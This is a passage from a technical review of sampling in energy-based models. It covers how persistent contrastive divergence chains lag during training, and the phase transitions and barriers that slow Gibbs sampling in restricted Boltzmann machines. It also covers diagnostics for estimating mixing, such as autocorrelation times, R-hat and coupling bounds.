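Persistent chains can reach such false modes because they keep running throughout training. If the parameters stopped moving, the chains would eventually reach equilibrium, so PCD with many chains can settle only where the model's equilibrium moments match the data's, even for $k=1$. Decelle and colleagues state that for the chains to stay near equilibrium at intermediate stages of training, the parameters' relaxation time must be much longer than the sampler's mixing time.

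The spring energy $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$ gives an example of what happens otherwise. Suppose that with exact averages, $\theta$ approaches the right value with a relaxation time of 1. Suppose then that the mean of very many persistent Langevin chains, initially at equilibrium, replaces the exact average, and that $\theta$ starts at distance 1 from the right value.

| Chains' relaxation time / parameter's relaxation time | Farthest overshoot past the right value |
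|---|---|
| 0.1 | none |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 |

When the chains are slow, their mean lags behind $\theta$, and the gradient keeps moving $\theta$ in the same direction after it has passed its target. $\theta$ then oscillates around the target, and the oscillations die out slowly. Oscillation begins once the ratio exceeds 1/4.

The same calculation applies to the weights of the two modes when they are near 70/30. With a second eigenvalue of 0.999 and ten steps per update, the chains need about 100 updates to relax. The learning rate for the bias must be below about 0.012 to avoid oscillation. It must be below about 0.005 for the bias to relax ten times more slowly than the chains, over about a thousand updates.

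Noise also limits the learning rate. Successive PCD estimates come from the same slowly changing chains, so averaging them over many updates removes less noise than averaging independent samples would. According to *Gradient Estimate Variance in CD and PCD* (2013), the mean of successive PCD estimates has a higher variance than with exact sampling, while CD estimates have a lower variance than with exact sampling. This helps explain why PCD needs smaller learning rates than CD.

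Valsecchi Oliva, Akyildiz and Duncan (2025), in *Uniform-in-time convergence bounds for Persistent Contrastive Divergence algorithms*, turn the condition into an error bound. They model training as two coupled Langevin processes, a slow one for the parameters and a fast one for the chains, and let $\varepsilon$ be the ratio of the parameter step size to the chain step size. They also add a little noise to the parameters. Averages over the slow process differ from those of training with exact gradients by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, and this bound does not grow as training continues. The full error bound has two more terms, which account for the finite step size and the finite number of chains.

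The theorem allows the training objective to be non-convex in the parameters, but one of its conditions on the sampler implies that the energy is strongly convex in $x$, with the same positive lower bound on its curvature for every $\theta$. Such a model has a single mode, so the theorem excludes the cases in which persistent chains are most likely to lag.

For models with several modes, the evidence is empirical. Béreux and colleagues liken PCD to slow cooling in which all the parameters change instead of the temperature. They report that on clustered data the persistent chains often drift quickly away from the model's equilibrium distribution and degrade the model. The sampler's mixing time also rises during training and peaks when the model learns a new mode, so a learning rate that satisfies the condition at the start can violate it later.

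## Calculations of how mixing slows as a model learns

In *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026) tracked the sampler's second eigenvalue while training an RBM small enough to check every average exactly. As training went on, the eigenvalue approached 1, the gradient estimates got worse, and the log-likelihood of the training data eventually fell. This calculation is infeasible for larger models, but statistical physics predicts when their samplers will slow down and by how much.

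### An RBM with 1,024 visible states

The RBM had 10 visible and 100 hidden units. Sekimoto and Yasuda drew 100 training points from another RBM of the same size, whose parameters were random numbers with standard deviation 0.1. They trained with 100 persistent chains and one Gibbs step per update. Because the RBM had only 1,024 visible states, they could compute the probability of each state, the log-likelihood and the model averages exactly. The gradient error was the mean absolute difference between these exact averages and the ones used in training.

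The eigenvalue takes more work. The probability $P(a,b)$ of going from visible state $a$ to $b$ in one step is a sum over all $2^{100}$ hidden configurations in between. Sekimoto and Yasuda therefore estimated it by simulation:

1. From each of the 1,024 states, run a single Gibbs step 32,768 times, about 34 million steps in all. The share of runs from $a$ that end in $b$ estimates $P(a,b)$.
2. Multiply each estimate by the exact probability of $a$, then average the resulting matrix with its transpose, because the true one is symmetric.
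3. Divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two states' probabilities, as in the derivation of the eigenvector expansion.
4. Remove the component along the leading eigenvector, which is known exactly, and take the largest remaining eigenvalue.

Sekimoto and Yasuda note that the result is biased, because the same noisy matrix is used to select the eigenvector and to estimate its eigenvalue. If ten directions all had a true eigenvalue of 0.50 and each estimate had an independent error of about 0.02, the largest of the ten would average 0.53. They add that the estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. A single estimate can be too high or too low, but the average over many estimates can only be too high, because the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is a convex function of its entries.

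The method also can't measure very long relaxation times. Suppose the chain had two states and switched between them with probability 0.00001 per step. Its relaxation time would be 50,000 steps, but there would be a 52% chance of no switches in the 65,536 simulated steps, and the estimated eigenvalue would then be exactly 1. The measurement shows that the eigenvalue came close to 1, but not how long the chains needed to be. The gradient errors, which don't depend on this estimate, rose over the same period.

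Sekimoto and Yasuda conclude that slow sampling caused the failure. The timing alone would not prove this, but a sampler that can jump between distant states made the failure less severe on the same data.

The training data probably had no clusters. In the RBM that generated them, two visible units interact through the hidden layer with an effective coupling of about 0.025, so the units are almost independent. The modes that slowed the sampler probably formed around individual training points, since 100 hidden units are enough to fit such modes. In larger models trained on clustered data, the modes come from the clusters in the data.

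### One mode and the ferromagnet

Any weight matrix is a sum of components $w_\alpha u_\alpha \bar u_\alpha^{\top}$, where $u_\alpha$ is a direction in the visible layer, $\bar u_\alpha$ a direction in the hidden layer, and the singular value $w_\alpha$ the strength of the connection between them. Suppose that only one component matters. If the units take the values $\pm1$, which makes the biases easier to ignore, summing out the hidden units gives the visible configuration $s$ the energy

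$$-\sum_a\log\cosh\!\big(\omega\,\bar u_a\,(u\cdot s)\big)\;\approx\;-\tfrac12\,\omega^2\,(u\cdot s)^2 ,$$

where $\omega$ is the singular value and the approximation holds for small projections $u\cdot s$.

This is the energy of the Mattis model, a simple model of a magnet in which every unit tends to align with a fixed pattern, and $\omega^2$ acts as the inverse temperature $\beta$. If the pattern is the same for all units, the Mattis model is the Ising model on the complete graph, which mixes fast for $\beta<1$ and exponentially slowly for $\beta>1$. Units with values 0 and 1 need weights four times as large for the same effect, so *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) gives $\beta=w^2/16$ for a standard RBM, with a critical singular value of 4.

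In a balanced example with $n$ visible and $n$ hidden units, every weight is $w/n$ and every bias is $-w/2$, so the only nonzero singular value is $w$. If a fraction $x$ of the visible units are on, each hidden unit turns on with probability $\sigma(w(x-\tfrac12))$. The slope of the sigmoid at zero is 1/4, so a small deviation from one half is multiplied by $w/4$ on the way to the hidden layer and again on the way back. For large $n$, the sampler's second eigenvalue is therefore $w^2/16$, the same $\beta$, and the relaxation time is $16/(16-w^2)$. This is 1.3 steps at $w=2$, 2.3 at $w=3$ and 4.3 at $w=3.5$.

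At $w=4$ the pull back towards one half vanishes to first order. Only a much weaker pull remains, proportional to the cube of the deviation, against random fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$. A scaling calculation gives a relaxation time of about $0.9\sqrt n$ steps, or 25 steps for 784 units in each layer and 100 steps for 12,544. Physicists call this growth near a transition critical slowing down. Bachtis and colleagues use the general theory of such transitions, which gives the same inverse dependence on $\beta_c-\beta$, where $\beta_c$ is the critical value. The relaxation times they measured in RBMs trained on MNIST handwritten digits, resized to several resolutions, followed the prediction.

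Biases shift the critical point. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$ for a unit that is on with probability $p$, so it is largest when units are on half of the time. Any imbalance reduces the slope, and the singular value must then be larger for the transition to occur. Bachtis and colleagues found the transition at a singular value of about 4 for photographs of faces, 4.45 for MNIST and 5.25 for human genomes.

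### One transition after another

Bachtis and colleagues also solved the training equations for a model with a single Gaussian hidden unit, in the limit of many visible units and a small learning rate. The data come from a Mattis model with $\beta>1$, so they form two clusters, whose average alignment with the pattern is $m$ and $-m$. At first the weights grow along the pattern as $e^{m^2t}$, where $t$ is training time, and stay constant in every other direction. At the end of training, the mean squared weight, which is the model's inverse temperature, equals $\beta$. This inverse temperature starts near zero and ends above 1, so training must cross the transition.

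Training passes through two transitions when the data has four clusters, at $\pm\xi^1$ and $\pm\xi^2$, where the patterns $\xi^1$ and $\xi^2$ have overlap $\kappa$. The model first learns the sum of the patterns, which is the first principal direction of the data, and its distribution splits into two modes. Each mode later splits in two along the difference of the patterns. The times of the two transitions are roughly proportional to $1/(r^2(1+\kappa))$ and $1/(p^2(1-\kappa))$, where $r>p$ are constants that depend on the data's temperature. At an overlap of 0.5, the second transition takes at least three times as long to occur as the first.

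Bachtis and colleagues looked for the same sequence in real training runs. They trained RBMs on MNIST, on faces and on 805 positions in human genomes, using persistent chains with 100 steps per update. For each singular direction they measured the susceptibility, which is the number of visible units times the variance of the samples' projection onto that direction. In an infinite model the susceptibility diverges at a continuous phase transition. In the RBMs it rose sharply as the first singular value approached its critical value, and it rose higher in larger models, in the proportion predicted for the magnet. The susceptibilities along later directions peaked similarly, one after another, when their singular values were near 4.

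Longer training chains would not remove these transitions. At the start of training, the model's correlations are close to zero, so the data average alone drives the weights, however long the chains are. Bachtis and colleagues found the same cascade when they trained on MNIST with CD-10 and with ten steps from random starts, although the susceptibility along the learned directions was often weaker. Chain length does affect how accurate the gradient is at the transitions.

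### Barriers that remain after the transition

During critical slowing down, the relaxation time grows as a power of the system size. Once the modes have separated, the time to cross between them grows exponentially with the system size. The table gives values for the balanced RBM with 784 units in each layer, after its transition. The relaxation times within a mode are the values for very large $n$.

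| Singular value | Share of units that match the mode's pattern | Relaxation time within a mode | Probability of a half-and-half state, relative to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 69% | 5.6 steps | 0.06 |
| 4.5 | 78% | 2.6 steps | $10^{-7}$ |
| 5.0 | 86% | 1.6 steps | $3\times10^{-25}$ |

At a singular value of 4.2, the chain still occasionally crosses between modes. At 5.0 it never will in practice, although it mixes faster within each mode than before. The relaxation time within a mode therefore peaks at the transition, while the relaxation time defined by the spectral gap keeps growing. Béreux and colleagues report that mixing time peaks at each new mode and that mixing is much faster afterwards. The faster mixing probably holds where the new modes still overlap, or for samples that already have the right share in each mode. For their clustered datasets, they estimate that a chain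 needs a million steps or more to get the weights of the modes right.

Barriers that stop a sampler which changes one unit at a time also stop block Gibbs sampling, even though each block Gibbs step redraws every unit. The step draws each layer given the other, and the other layer is still in the old mode. *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021) studied solvable models from statistical mechanics and found block Gibbs sampling no more efficient than classical Metropolis-Hastings sampling of the visible units.

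### Abrupt transitions when the temperature varies

During training, new modes start from the same place and move apart gradually. Changing the temperature of a trained model, which means multiplying all its parameters by a common factor $b$, can have a much more sudden effect. Suppose that each configuration in mode A has an energy 100 units lower than each one in mode B, but B contains $e^{100}$ times as many configurations. At $b=1$ the modes have equal weight. At $b=0.95$, B has about 148 times the weight of A, and at $b=1.05$, A has about 148 times the weight of B. With twice as many units, the energy difference and the logarithm of the ratio of configurations would typically both double, and changing $b$ by 5% would make one mode about 22,000 times as heavy as the other.

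Physicists call such a switch a first-order, or discontinuous, transition. Neither mode moves towards the other as their weights change, so chains in the mode that is losing weight have no easy way to leave it. Béreux and colleagues say this is why methods that sample copies of the model at several temperatures often work badly on clustered data.

Bachtis and colleagues produced the same effect with a bias. They took an RBM that had passed its first transition while training on 128 by 128 pixel images of faces, and added a field that favoured one of its two modes. They slowly raised the field, lowered it until it favoured the other mode, and then returned it to zero. The samples stayed in the old mode well after the new one had become more probable, a lag known as hysteresis. Training also changes biases, and they warn that changing parameters such as a local bias could lead to abrupt transitions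 that harm sampling.

### Why clustered data are harder

Whether a transition leaves a barrier behind depends on the data. Béreux and colleagues compare datasets by projecting them onto their first two principal directions. Human genomes form distant clusters that correspond to the continents people's ancestors came from. MNIST images also form distant clusters if only the digits 0 and 1 are kept. Béreux and colleagues say that such clusters are typical of genomic and protein data, where they often correspond to known labels. The full MNIST dataset has a rather compact projection, as do photographs of faces. In MNIST, the other eight digits presumably fill much of the space between the zeros and the ones.

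When a model learns the first principal directions of a compact dataset, its distribution widens without splitting into isolated modes. With clustered data the distribution does split, and the chains have to put the right share of samples in each cluster before the barriers between clusters become too high to cross. Consistent with this, Béreux and colleagues found that putting the principal directions into the weights before training, which skips the first transitions, greatly improved the models of clustered data but was not particularly useful for faces or the full MNIST set.

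Mixing depends on the tightness of the clusters as well as their number. In the balanced RBM, a mode whose units match its pattern 69% of the time has a barrier of about 3 units of energy, and one whose units match 86% of the time has a barrier of 56. A protein family with many conserved positions is more like the second mode.

### Conditions under which Gibbs sampling provably mixes fast

The calculations for large RBMs above rely on a single dominant component or on limits of infinite size. Proofs for finite RBMs are scarce. Tosh, in *Mixing Rates for the Gibbs Sampler over Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gave a condition that holds for any biases. Add up the absolute weights attached to each unit, and let $A$ be the largest total for a hidden unit and $B$ the largest for a visible one. If $AB<4$, the mixing time of an RBM with $n$ visible units is at most

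$$1+\frac{\ln(4n)}{\ln 4-\ln(AB)} .$$

With 784 visible units and $AB=1$, seven steps are enough.

The proof uses two chains that start from different states and share random numbers, and tracks the number of units on which they disagree. A hidden unit that differs between the chains changes the inputs of the visible units by at most $A$ in total, and Tosh bounds the expected number of new disagreements by $A/2$. The same argument gives $B/2$ for the next half-step. Each full step therefore shrinks the expected number of disagreements by a factor of at least $4/(AB)$, and the chains soon coincide.

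The bound can be tightened by replacing the half with a quarter, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. The same proof then needs only $AB<16$. In the balanced RBM, $A$ and $B$ both equal $w$, so the condition becomes $w<4$, and slow mixing begins at exactly $w=4$. No weaker condition on $AB$ would therefore guarantee fast mixing for general RBMs. The condition is of little help for trained models, because no singular value exceeds $\sqrt{AB}$. An RBM that satisfies it has all its singular values below 4 and has not yet learned its first mode.

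*A phase transition in sampling from Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Kwon, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proves how mixing time grows with model size on either side of the threshold in one family of models. Both layers have $n$ units, every weight is $c/n$, and there are no biases. The mixing time grows at most as $\log n$ when $c$ is above about $-5.87$, and exponentially when $c$ is below it. At the critical value, the growth is polynomial, with a proven lower bound of nearly $n^{1/4}$ and an upper bound of $n^5$.

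The critical value follows from the same rule as in the balanced RBM. For large $n$, the fraction of units that are on in one layer determines the fraction in the other through the map $x\mapsto\sigma(cx)$, which has one fixed point. At $c=-5.87$ the fixed point is 0.218 and the slope of the sigmoid there is 0.170, so the slope of the map has magnitude $5.87\times0.170\approx1$. Below this value of $c$ the fixed point is unstable. At $c=-8$ the equilibrium distribution has one mode with about 45% of the visible units and 3% of the hidden units on, and another with these fractions swapped.

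Mixing is fast in this family for every positive $c$, because without biases strong positive weights turn every unit on. Feng and colleagues prove, much more generally, that if every nonzero weight is at least some constant $c>0$ and no bias is negative, the mixing time grows at most as a power of $\log n$, however large the weights are and whichever units are connected. The result also allows negative biases that stay above $-c/2$ by a fixed margin. The proof doesn't cover weights that shrink as the model grows, such as $1/n$, though Feng and colleagues believe the theorem holds for such weights too.

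The condition on the biases is essential. Replacing every hidden value $h$ by $1-h$ makes negative weights positive and changes the visible biases to compensate. Kwon and colleagues' slow RBM with $c=-8$ is therefore the same, up to relabelling, as one with positive weights $8/n$ and visible biases of $-8$. Training adjusts the biases to match how often each pixel or gene is on, and it can make them negative.

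### When sampling is hard for every algorithm

Tosh also constructed RBMs on which Gibbs sampling is slow. Each starts from a configuration with half of the units on in each layer. The weight between two units is $r$ if they agree in that configuration and $-r$ if they don't. The configuration and its mirror image then share the lowest energy, and the chain rarely leaves either. With 784 units in each layer, $r = 0.058$ is enough to push the mixing time above a million steps.

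That RBM is easy to sample in another way, because its energy depends only on how many units are on in each of four groups. A program can enumerate the counts and draw from them directly. For RBMs in general, Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate* that if RP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can take an arbitrary RBM and produce samples within total variation distance 1/12 of its distribution. RP ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that, roughly, randomized algorithms can't solve all NP problems quickly.

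Their proof starts from the problem of finding the lowest energy of an RBM without biases, which is NP-hard even to approximate within some constant factor. With $n$ units in each layer, the normalizing constant $Z$ is between $e^{M}$ and $4^n e^{M}$, where $-M$ is the lowest energy. If $M$ grows faster than $n$, the factor $4^n$ matters little, and even a rough estimate of $Z$ gives a good approximation of the lowest energy. A good sampler would provide such an estimate by sampling the first unit, fixing it at its more common value, sampling the second given the first, and so on. The product of the observed frequencies estimates the probability of a single configuration, and that probability and the configuration's energy together give $Z$.

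The argument requires weights that may grow faster than the number of units, so a single weight could be in the hundreds in an RBM of ordinary size. It rules out a sampler that works for every RBM but does not show that any particular RBM trained on data is hard to sample.

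## How mixing is estimated in models too large to enumerate

Sekimoto and Yasuda could estimate the second eigenvalue of their sampler because the RBM had only 1,024 visible states. An RBM for images of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$, so researchers can judge its mixing only from the output of the chains. They measure how long a quantity stays correlated with its earlier values, compare chains started from different states, or count how often a chain changes modes. All of these methods can badly underestimate the mixing time if every chain misses the same mode.

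### Autocorrelation time

Decelle and colleagues measure the autocorrelation time of an RBM by first running the chains for about 10,000 steps and discarding them, so that the starting point no longer matters. At each later step $t$ they compute every visible unit's probability of being on, given the hidden layer, which is $m_i(t)=\sigma(b_i+\sum_a w_{ia}h_a(t))$. They subtract its long-run average $\bar m_i$, which they take from a simulation of 100,000 steps, and compute

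$$\rho(t)=\frac{C(t)}{C(0)},\qquad C(t)=\frac1{N_v}\sum_i\big(m_i(t)-\bar m_i\big)\big(m_i(0)-\bar m_i\big),$$

where $N_v$ is the number of visible units. The function starts at 1 and falls towards 0. They fit it with $A\,e^{-t/t_\alpha}$, and $t_\alpha$ is the exponential autocorrelation time.

The fit has this form because, at large $t$, only the slowest-decaying eigenvector that overlaps with the statistic still contributes. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives $t_\alpha=-1/\ln 0.999$, or 999.5 steps, which is almost equal to the relaxation time.

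The amplitude $A$ matters because the fast parts of the autocorrelation decay first. Suppose 99% of a statistic's variance lies on an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 and 1% on one with eigenvalue 0.999. After five steps the autocorrelation is below 0.05, and a fit to the first few steps gives a time of about 1.4 steps. A fit that starts at step 15 gives 1,000 steps with $A=0.01$. But in a run of 10,000 steps, each estimated autocorrelation has noise of about 0.013, which is enough to hide the slow part.

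The integrated autocorrelation time adds up the correlations instead:

$$\tau_{\text{int}}=1+2\sum_{t\ge1}\rho(t).$$

An average over $N$ correlated steps is as precise as an average over $N/\tau_{\text{int}}$ independent samples, and $N/\tau_{\text{int}}$ is called the effective sample size. For the mode of the two-state chain with relaxation time 1,000, $\tau_{\text{int}}$ is 1,999, so 200,000 steps have an effective sample size of about 100. For the statistic with 1% of its variance on the slow eigenvector, $\tau_{\text{int}}$ is only 23. The integrated time therefore shows how precise an average is, while the exponential time is the better guide to how many steps to discard at the start.

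The sum has to be cut off at some lag, because the estimated correlations at long lags are mostly noise. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule by the statistician Charles Geyer, which adds the correlations in pairs, $\rho(2t)+\rho(2t+1)$. For a reversible chain, each pair is proportional to $\sum_j a_j^2\lambda_j^{2t}(1+\lambda_j)$, where $a_j$ is the component of the measured quantity along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. This is never negative, so the first negative pair must be due to noise, and the sum stops before it.

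Both times are reliable only if the chain has reached equilibrium and $\bar m_i$ is the right average. If the chain never leaves one mode, it fluctuates around that mode's average, and its measured autocorrelation time is the relaxation time within the mode. That time can be a few steps even when crossing to another mode takes a million.

### Runs from noise and from the data

The thermalization time directly measures how long a chain takes to lose the influence of its start. To estimate it, Decelle and colleagues hold the model fixed and run one set of chains from random noise and another from the training data. At each step they average a quantity over each set, and the thermalization time is the step after which both averages have settled at the same constant value. Their main example of such a quantity is the error in the power spectrum, which compares the strength of coarse and fine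 detail in the generated images with that in the data.

In the two-state chain, suppose one set of chains starts in mode A and the other in mode B. After $t$ steps, their shares in A differ by $0.999^t$. With 1,000 chains in each set, the sampling noise is about 0.02, so the curves merge after roughly 3,800 steps. This agrees with the rule Decelle and colleagues quote, that thermalization typically takes a few times $t_\alpha$.

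They treat $t_\alpha$ as a lower guide and the thermalization time from noise as a safe upper guide for the number of steps $k$ needed to train an equilibrium model. After $t_\alpha$ steps, 37% of the slowest error remains, and shorter chains leave more. After the thermalization time, chains started from noise have lost their initial error, and persistent chains that start closer to equilibrium may need fewer steps. In the two-mode example with data split 70/30, training with $k=1{,}000$ gave weights of about 82/18, and training with $k=3{,}800$ gave 70.5/29.5. Both guides apply only to the model on which they were measured. Decelle and colleagues found that both times grow during training, so a $k$ that is long enough at first may later be too short.

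The training data are a useful second starting point because they come from outside the model. Someone sampling a Bayesian posterior usually has no examples of what the samples should look like, but someone training an energy-based model has thousands. If the model has learned the clusters in the data, chains started from the data begin in all of its main modes, in roughly the right proportions. Chains started from noise may all fall into whichever mode is easiest to reach. In a model with two equal modes, the two sets of chains then differ by 50 percentage points in the share in each mode, and the difference lasts for thousands of steps.

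This check fails if both starts are wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives mode A 90% of the weight, but starting from noise and starting from data both put half of the chains in each mode. The two curves agree from step 0, but both are wrong. The share of chains in mode A rises from 50% to 54% in the first 100 steps and takes thousands more to reach 90%. The curves therefore have to be flat as well as equal, and a short run can look flat because the share changes by only 0.4 percentage points over ten steps.

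Contrastive divergence can also leave false modes in a model, in regions that contain no data. If chains started from noise don't reach these modes either, both sets of chains miss them. If the model fits the data poorly, the data are not typical samples from it and are just another arbitrary starting point. Sometimes the curves from the two sets of chains never meet, as Decelle and colleagues found for models trained with ten steps of contrastive divergence. The experiment then gives only a lower bound on the thermalization time.

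The choice of average matters too. Shifting an image sideways, with the pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, doesn't change its power spectrum. If two modes contained the same shapes in different positions, the average power spectrum would therefore be the same however the chains were divided between them.

### R-hat

The most widely used diagnostic in Bayesian statistics, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Run $M$ chains of $N$ steps and choose a statistic $f$. Let $\bar f_m$ and $s_m^2$ be its mean and variance in chain $m$, and $\bar f$ its mean over all chains. Then

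$$B=\frac{N}{M-1}\sum_m(\bar f_m-\bar f)^2,\qquad W=\frac1M\sum_m s_m^2,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac1N B}{W}} .$$

If every chain explores the whole distribution, the chain means agree and R-hat approaches 1. If the chains stay in different regions, $B$ and R-hat are both large. The current standard version splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which also detects a chain that is still drifting.

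Vehtari and colleagues showed that this version can miss serious problems. In one test, one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, and R-hat stayed well under the traditional threshold of 1.1. Their version makes two changes:

- **Rank normalization** replaces each value by its rank among all the draws and converts the ranks to the scale of a normal distribution. R-hat then works even for statistics with infinite variance.
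- **Folding** replaces each value by its distance from the median, which reveals chains that have the same centre but different spreads.

The final R-hat is the larger of the rank-normalized values with and without folding. Vehtari et al. (2021) recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and a total effective sample size of at least 400.

For a single binary unit of a Boltzmann machine, these changes usually make no difference, because the transformed variable still has only two values and R-hat does not depend on what those values are. The changes matter for quantities such as the energy.

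R-hat detects separate modes only if the chosen statistic differs enough between them. Suppose two of four long chains are in each mode, and the statistic has standard deviation 1 within a mode. If its mean differs by 2 between the modes, R-hat is 1.46. If the mean differs by 0.2, R-hat is 1.006, which is below the strict threshold of 1.01. R-hat exceeds that threshold only if the difference is more than about 0.27. The mean of a single pixel may differ by less than that between two modes, so it is better to compute R-hat for statistics that separate the clusters in the data, such as projections onto the principal directions.

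A large R-hat does not show why the chains disagree. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) proposes computing R-hat for every pair of chains and connecting the pairs whose value is below a threshold, by default 1.05. Chains that explore the same mode then form a connected group. A chain connected to no other has either found a mode that no other chain found or failed to mix.

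This takes many chains. If $n$ chains fall at random into $M$ equally likely modes, the expected number of chains alone in their mode is $n(1-1/M)^{n-1}$. For ten modes, say one per digit, that is 2.7 with 20 chains and 0.3 with 50. Gu and colleagues also note that chains can form a single group either because each has explored the whole distribution or because all have explored the same mode.

### Four chains in one mode

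The two-state chain with relaxation time 1,000 switches modes with probability 0.0005 per step, while an added detail variable flips with probability 0.25 per step. A run of 200 steps stays in its starting mode with probability $0.9995^{200}\approx0.90$. Four such runs from the same mode all stay there with probability $0.9995^{800}\approx0.67$.

Someone who monitors only the detail sees no sign of trouble. The detail's autocorrelation halves at every step, and chains that start with different details have the same average after about ten steps. The 800 steps have an effective sample size of about 267, and R-hat averages about 1.01, which is borderline under the strict rule only because the runs are so short. With 300 steps per chain, the effective sample size is 400 and R-hat averages 1.007, so the runs typically meet both strict numerical criteria. The probability that all four chains have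 stayed in their starting mode is still 0.55. When they have, the mode variable is constant, so its within-chain variance is zero and its R-hat is undefined.

The four chains estimate the other mode's share as zero, but its true share is 50%. The effective sample size does not include this error, because it measures only the random variation of an average. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) puts bias and random variation on the same scale. An average with a bias $d$ is no more accurate than an average of $\sigma^2/d^2$ independent samples, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the statistic. Here the bias is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the 800 steps estimate each mode's share no more accurately than one independent sample would.

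The same paper shows the effect with a standard sampler. It ran four chains of Langevin dynamics with an acceptance test on two well-separated Gaussians of equal weight. The chains all started in the same Gaussian and ran for 20,000 steps each. None reached the other Gaussian. Across 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat was 1.0023 and the smallest effective sample size was 4,858.

More varied starts reduce the risk. If each of the four chains in the 200-step example starts in a random mode, they all start in the same one with probability 1/8, and the failure probability falls from 0.67 to 0.08. But chains started from noise may not split evenly between the modes. If 95% of them fall into one mode, all four chains do so with probability 0.81.

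Running more chains also helps, unless mixing is too slow. In this example, a thousand chains of 200 steps would make about 100 switches, so the second mode would be easy to detect. If the relaxation time were a million steps, the same chains would have a 0.90 probability of making no switches.

Independence Metropolis-Hastings, which is used to correct samples from generative models, draws every proposal from one fixed distribution, whatever the chain's current state. Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, proves that R-hat and similar diagnostics can validate inaccurate runs of this sampler. Suppose half of the target's probability lies in a region that the proposals hit once in a million draws. Four chains of 1,000 steps all miss the region with probability 0.996, and they may agree perfectly about the other half. Brown also proves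 that, under certain conditions in high dimension, the logarithm of the required number of steps is approximately the relative entropy between target and proposal, so a relative entropy of 20 means about 500 million steps.

### Coupling two chains

A coupling gives a bound on the distance from equilibrium, which R-hat and the autocorrelation time do not. It runs two chains with shared random numbers so that they can land on exactly the same configuration. *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings* (Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti, 2019) gives a procedure for estimating this bound.

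1. Choose a starting distribution and a lag $L$. Start chain $X$ and run it alone for $L$ steps.
2. Start chain $Y$ from the same distribution.
3. Move both chains together. Each one, looked at alone, follows the ordinary sampler, and once the two coincide they stay together.
4. Record the meeting time $\tau$, counted in steps of $X$. Repeat with many independent pairs.

Let $\mu_t$ be the distribution of a single chain after $t$ steps. For each pair, let $J_t$ be $(\tau-L-t)/L$, rounded up to a whole number and replaced by zero if it is negative. The expected value of $J_t$ bounds the distance from equilibrium:

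$$\|\mu_t-\pi\|\le \mathbb{E}[J_t].$$

The reason is that $X$ is $L$ steps ahead. The probability that the chains are still apart when $Y$ has taken $t$ steps is at least the distance between $\mu_{t+L}$ and $\mu_t$. The sum of these distances at $t$, $t+L$, $t+2L$ and so on is at least the distance from $\mu_t$ to equilibrium.

In Gibbs sampling, the simplest coupling uses one random number per unit for both chains. A unit turns on in each chain if the number is below its probability of being on there, so the chains disagree on it with probability equal to the difference between the two probabilities. Tosh's proof of fast mixing in RBMs with small weights uses the same coupling. *A simple Markov chain for independent Bernoulli variables conditioned on their sum* (2020) applies the full coupling method to a sampler of binary vectors, using 500 pairs of chains with a lag of 1, and reports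 the first step at which the estimated bound falls below 0.01.

The two-state chain shows why the lag matters. Let both chains start in mode A, where the true distance from equilibrium is 0.5. With $L=1$, only one pair in 2,000 on average has $X$ in mode B when $Y$ starts. If the two chains are in the same mode, they move together from then on. If they are in different modes, they meet with probability 0.001 per step, so they need about 1,000 steps. One pair in 2,000 therefore contributes about 1,000 to the average and the others contribute nothing, which gives the correct value of 0.5. But a sample of 500 pairs has a 0.78 probability of including no such pair, and a sample of 1,000 has a 0.61 probability. Without one, the estimated distance is zero after a single step.

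With $L=1{,}000$, the chains begin in different modes in 32% of pairs. The expected bound is the same, and a few hundred pairs are enough to estimate it, but each pair takes 1,000 extra steps.

Biswas and colleagues had the same problem with two Gaussians centred at $-4$ and 4 and chains that started near 10. With a lag of 1, the first 1,000 pairs all met quickly in the nearer mode. Among 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, one chain sometimes jumped to the other mode before the pair met, and the estimated bounds were completely different. With a lag of 18,000, the three sample sizes gave the same curve. Biswas and colleagues suggest increasing $L$ until the estimated bound at step 0 is close to 1. In the two-state example, though, an estimate that starts with no split pairs does not indicate how large $L$ has to be.

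Biswas and colleagues also tested an Ising model with strong couplings, a grid of 32 by 32 units that prefer to agree with their neighbours. For a Gibbs sampler that updates one unit at a time, they used a lag of a million steps and 500 pairs of chains, and the bound stayed on a plateau. They warn that someone who watched only a summary, such as the number of agreeing neighbours, might declare convergence once that summary stabilized.

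Coupling many chains avoids the need for a lag. In an older method by Valen Johnson, several chains start at the same time, and the probability that they have not all met, divided by a correction for the starting distribution, bounds the distance to the stationary distribution. *Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis-Hastings* (2026) adds a second bound and suggests using the smaller of the two. Its examples include 32 and 64 chains in three dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds of units in a typical RBM.

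*General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Corenflos and Dau, 2025) gives each chain a weight equal to the model's unnormalized probability of its starting point divided by the probability of starting there. When two coupled chains meet, each takes the average of their weights. As the number of chains grows, the spread of the weights gives an upper bound on the total variation distance, and also on the relative entropy. The bound is valid from the first step but looser than the one from lagged chains. In a large model with chains started from noise, one of 1,000 chains could easily have nearly all the weight, and the bound on the distance would then be 0.999 until that chain had met others.

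All these bounds apply to chains run from the chosen starting distribution. The mixing time is defined for the worst start, from which chains may mix more slowly. The chosen start is the relevant one for training, provided that training uses it too.

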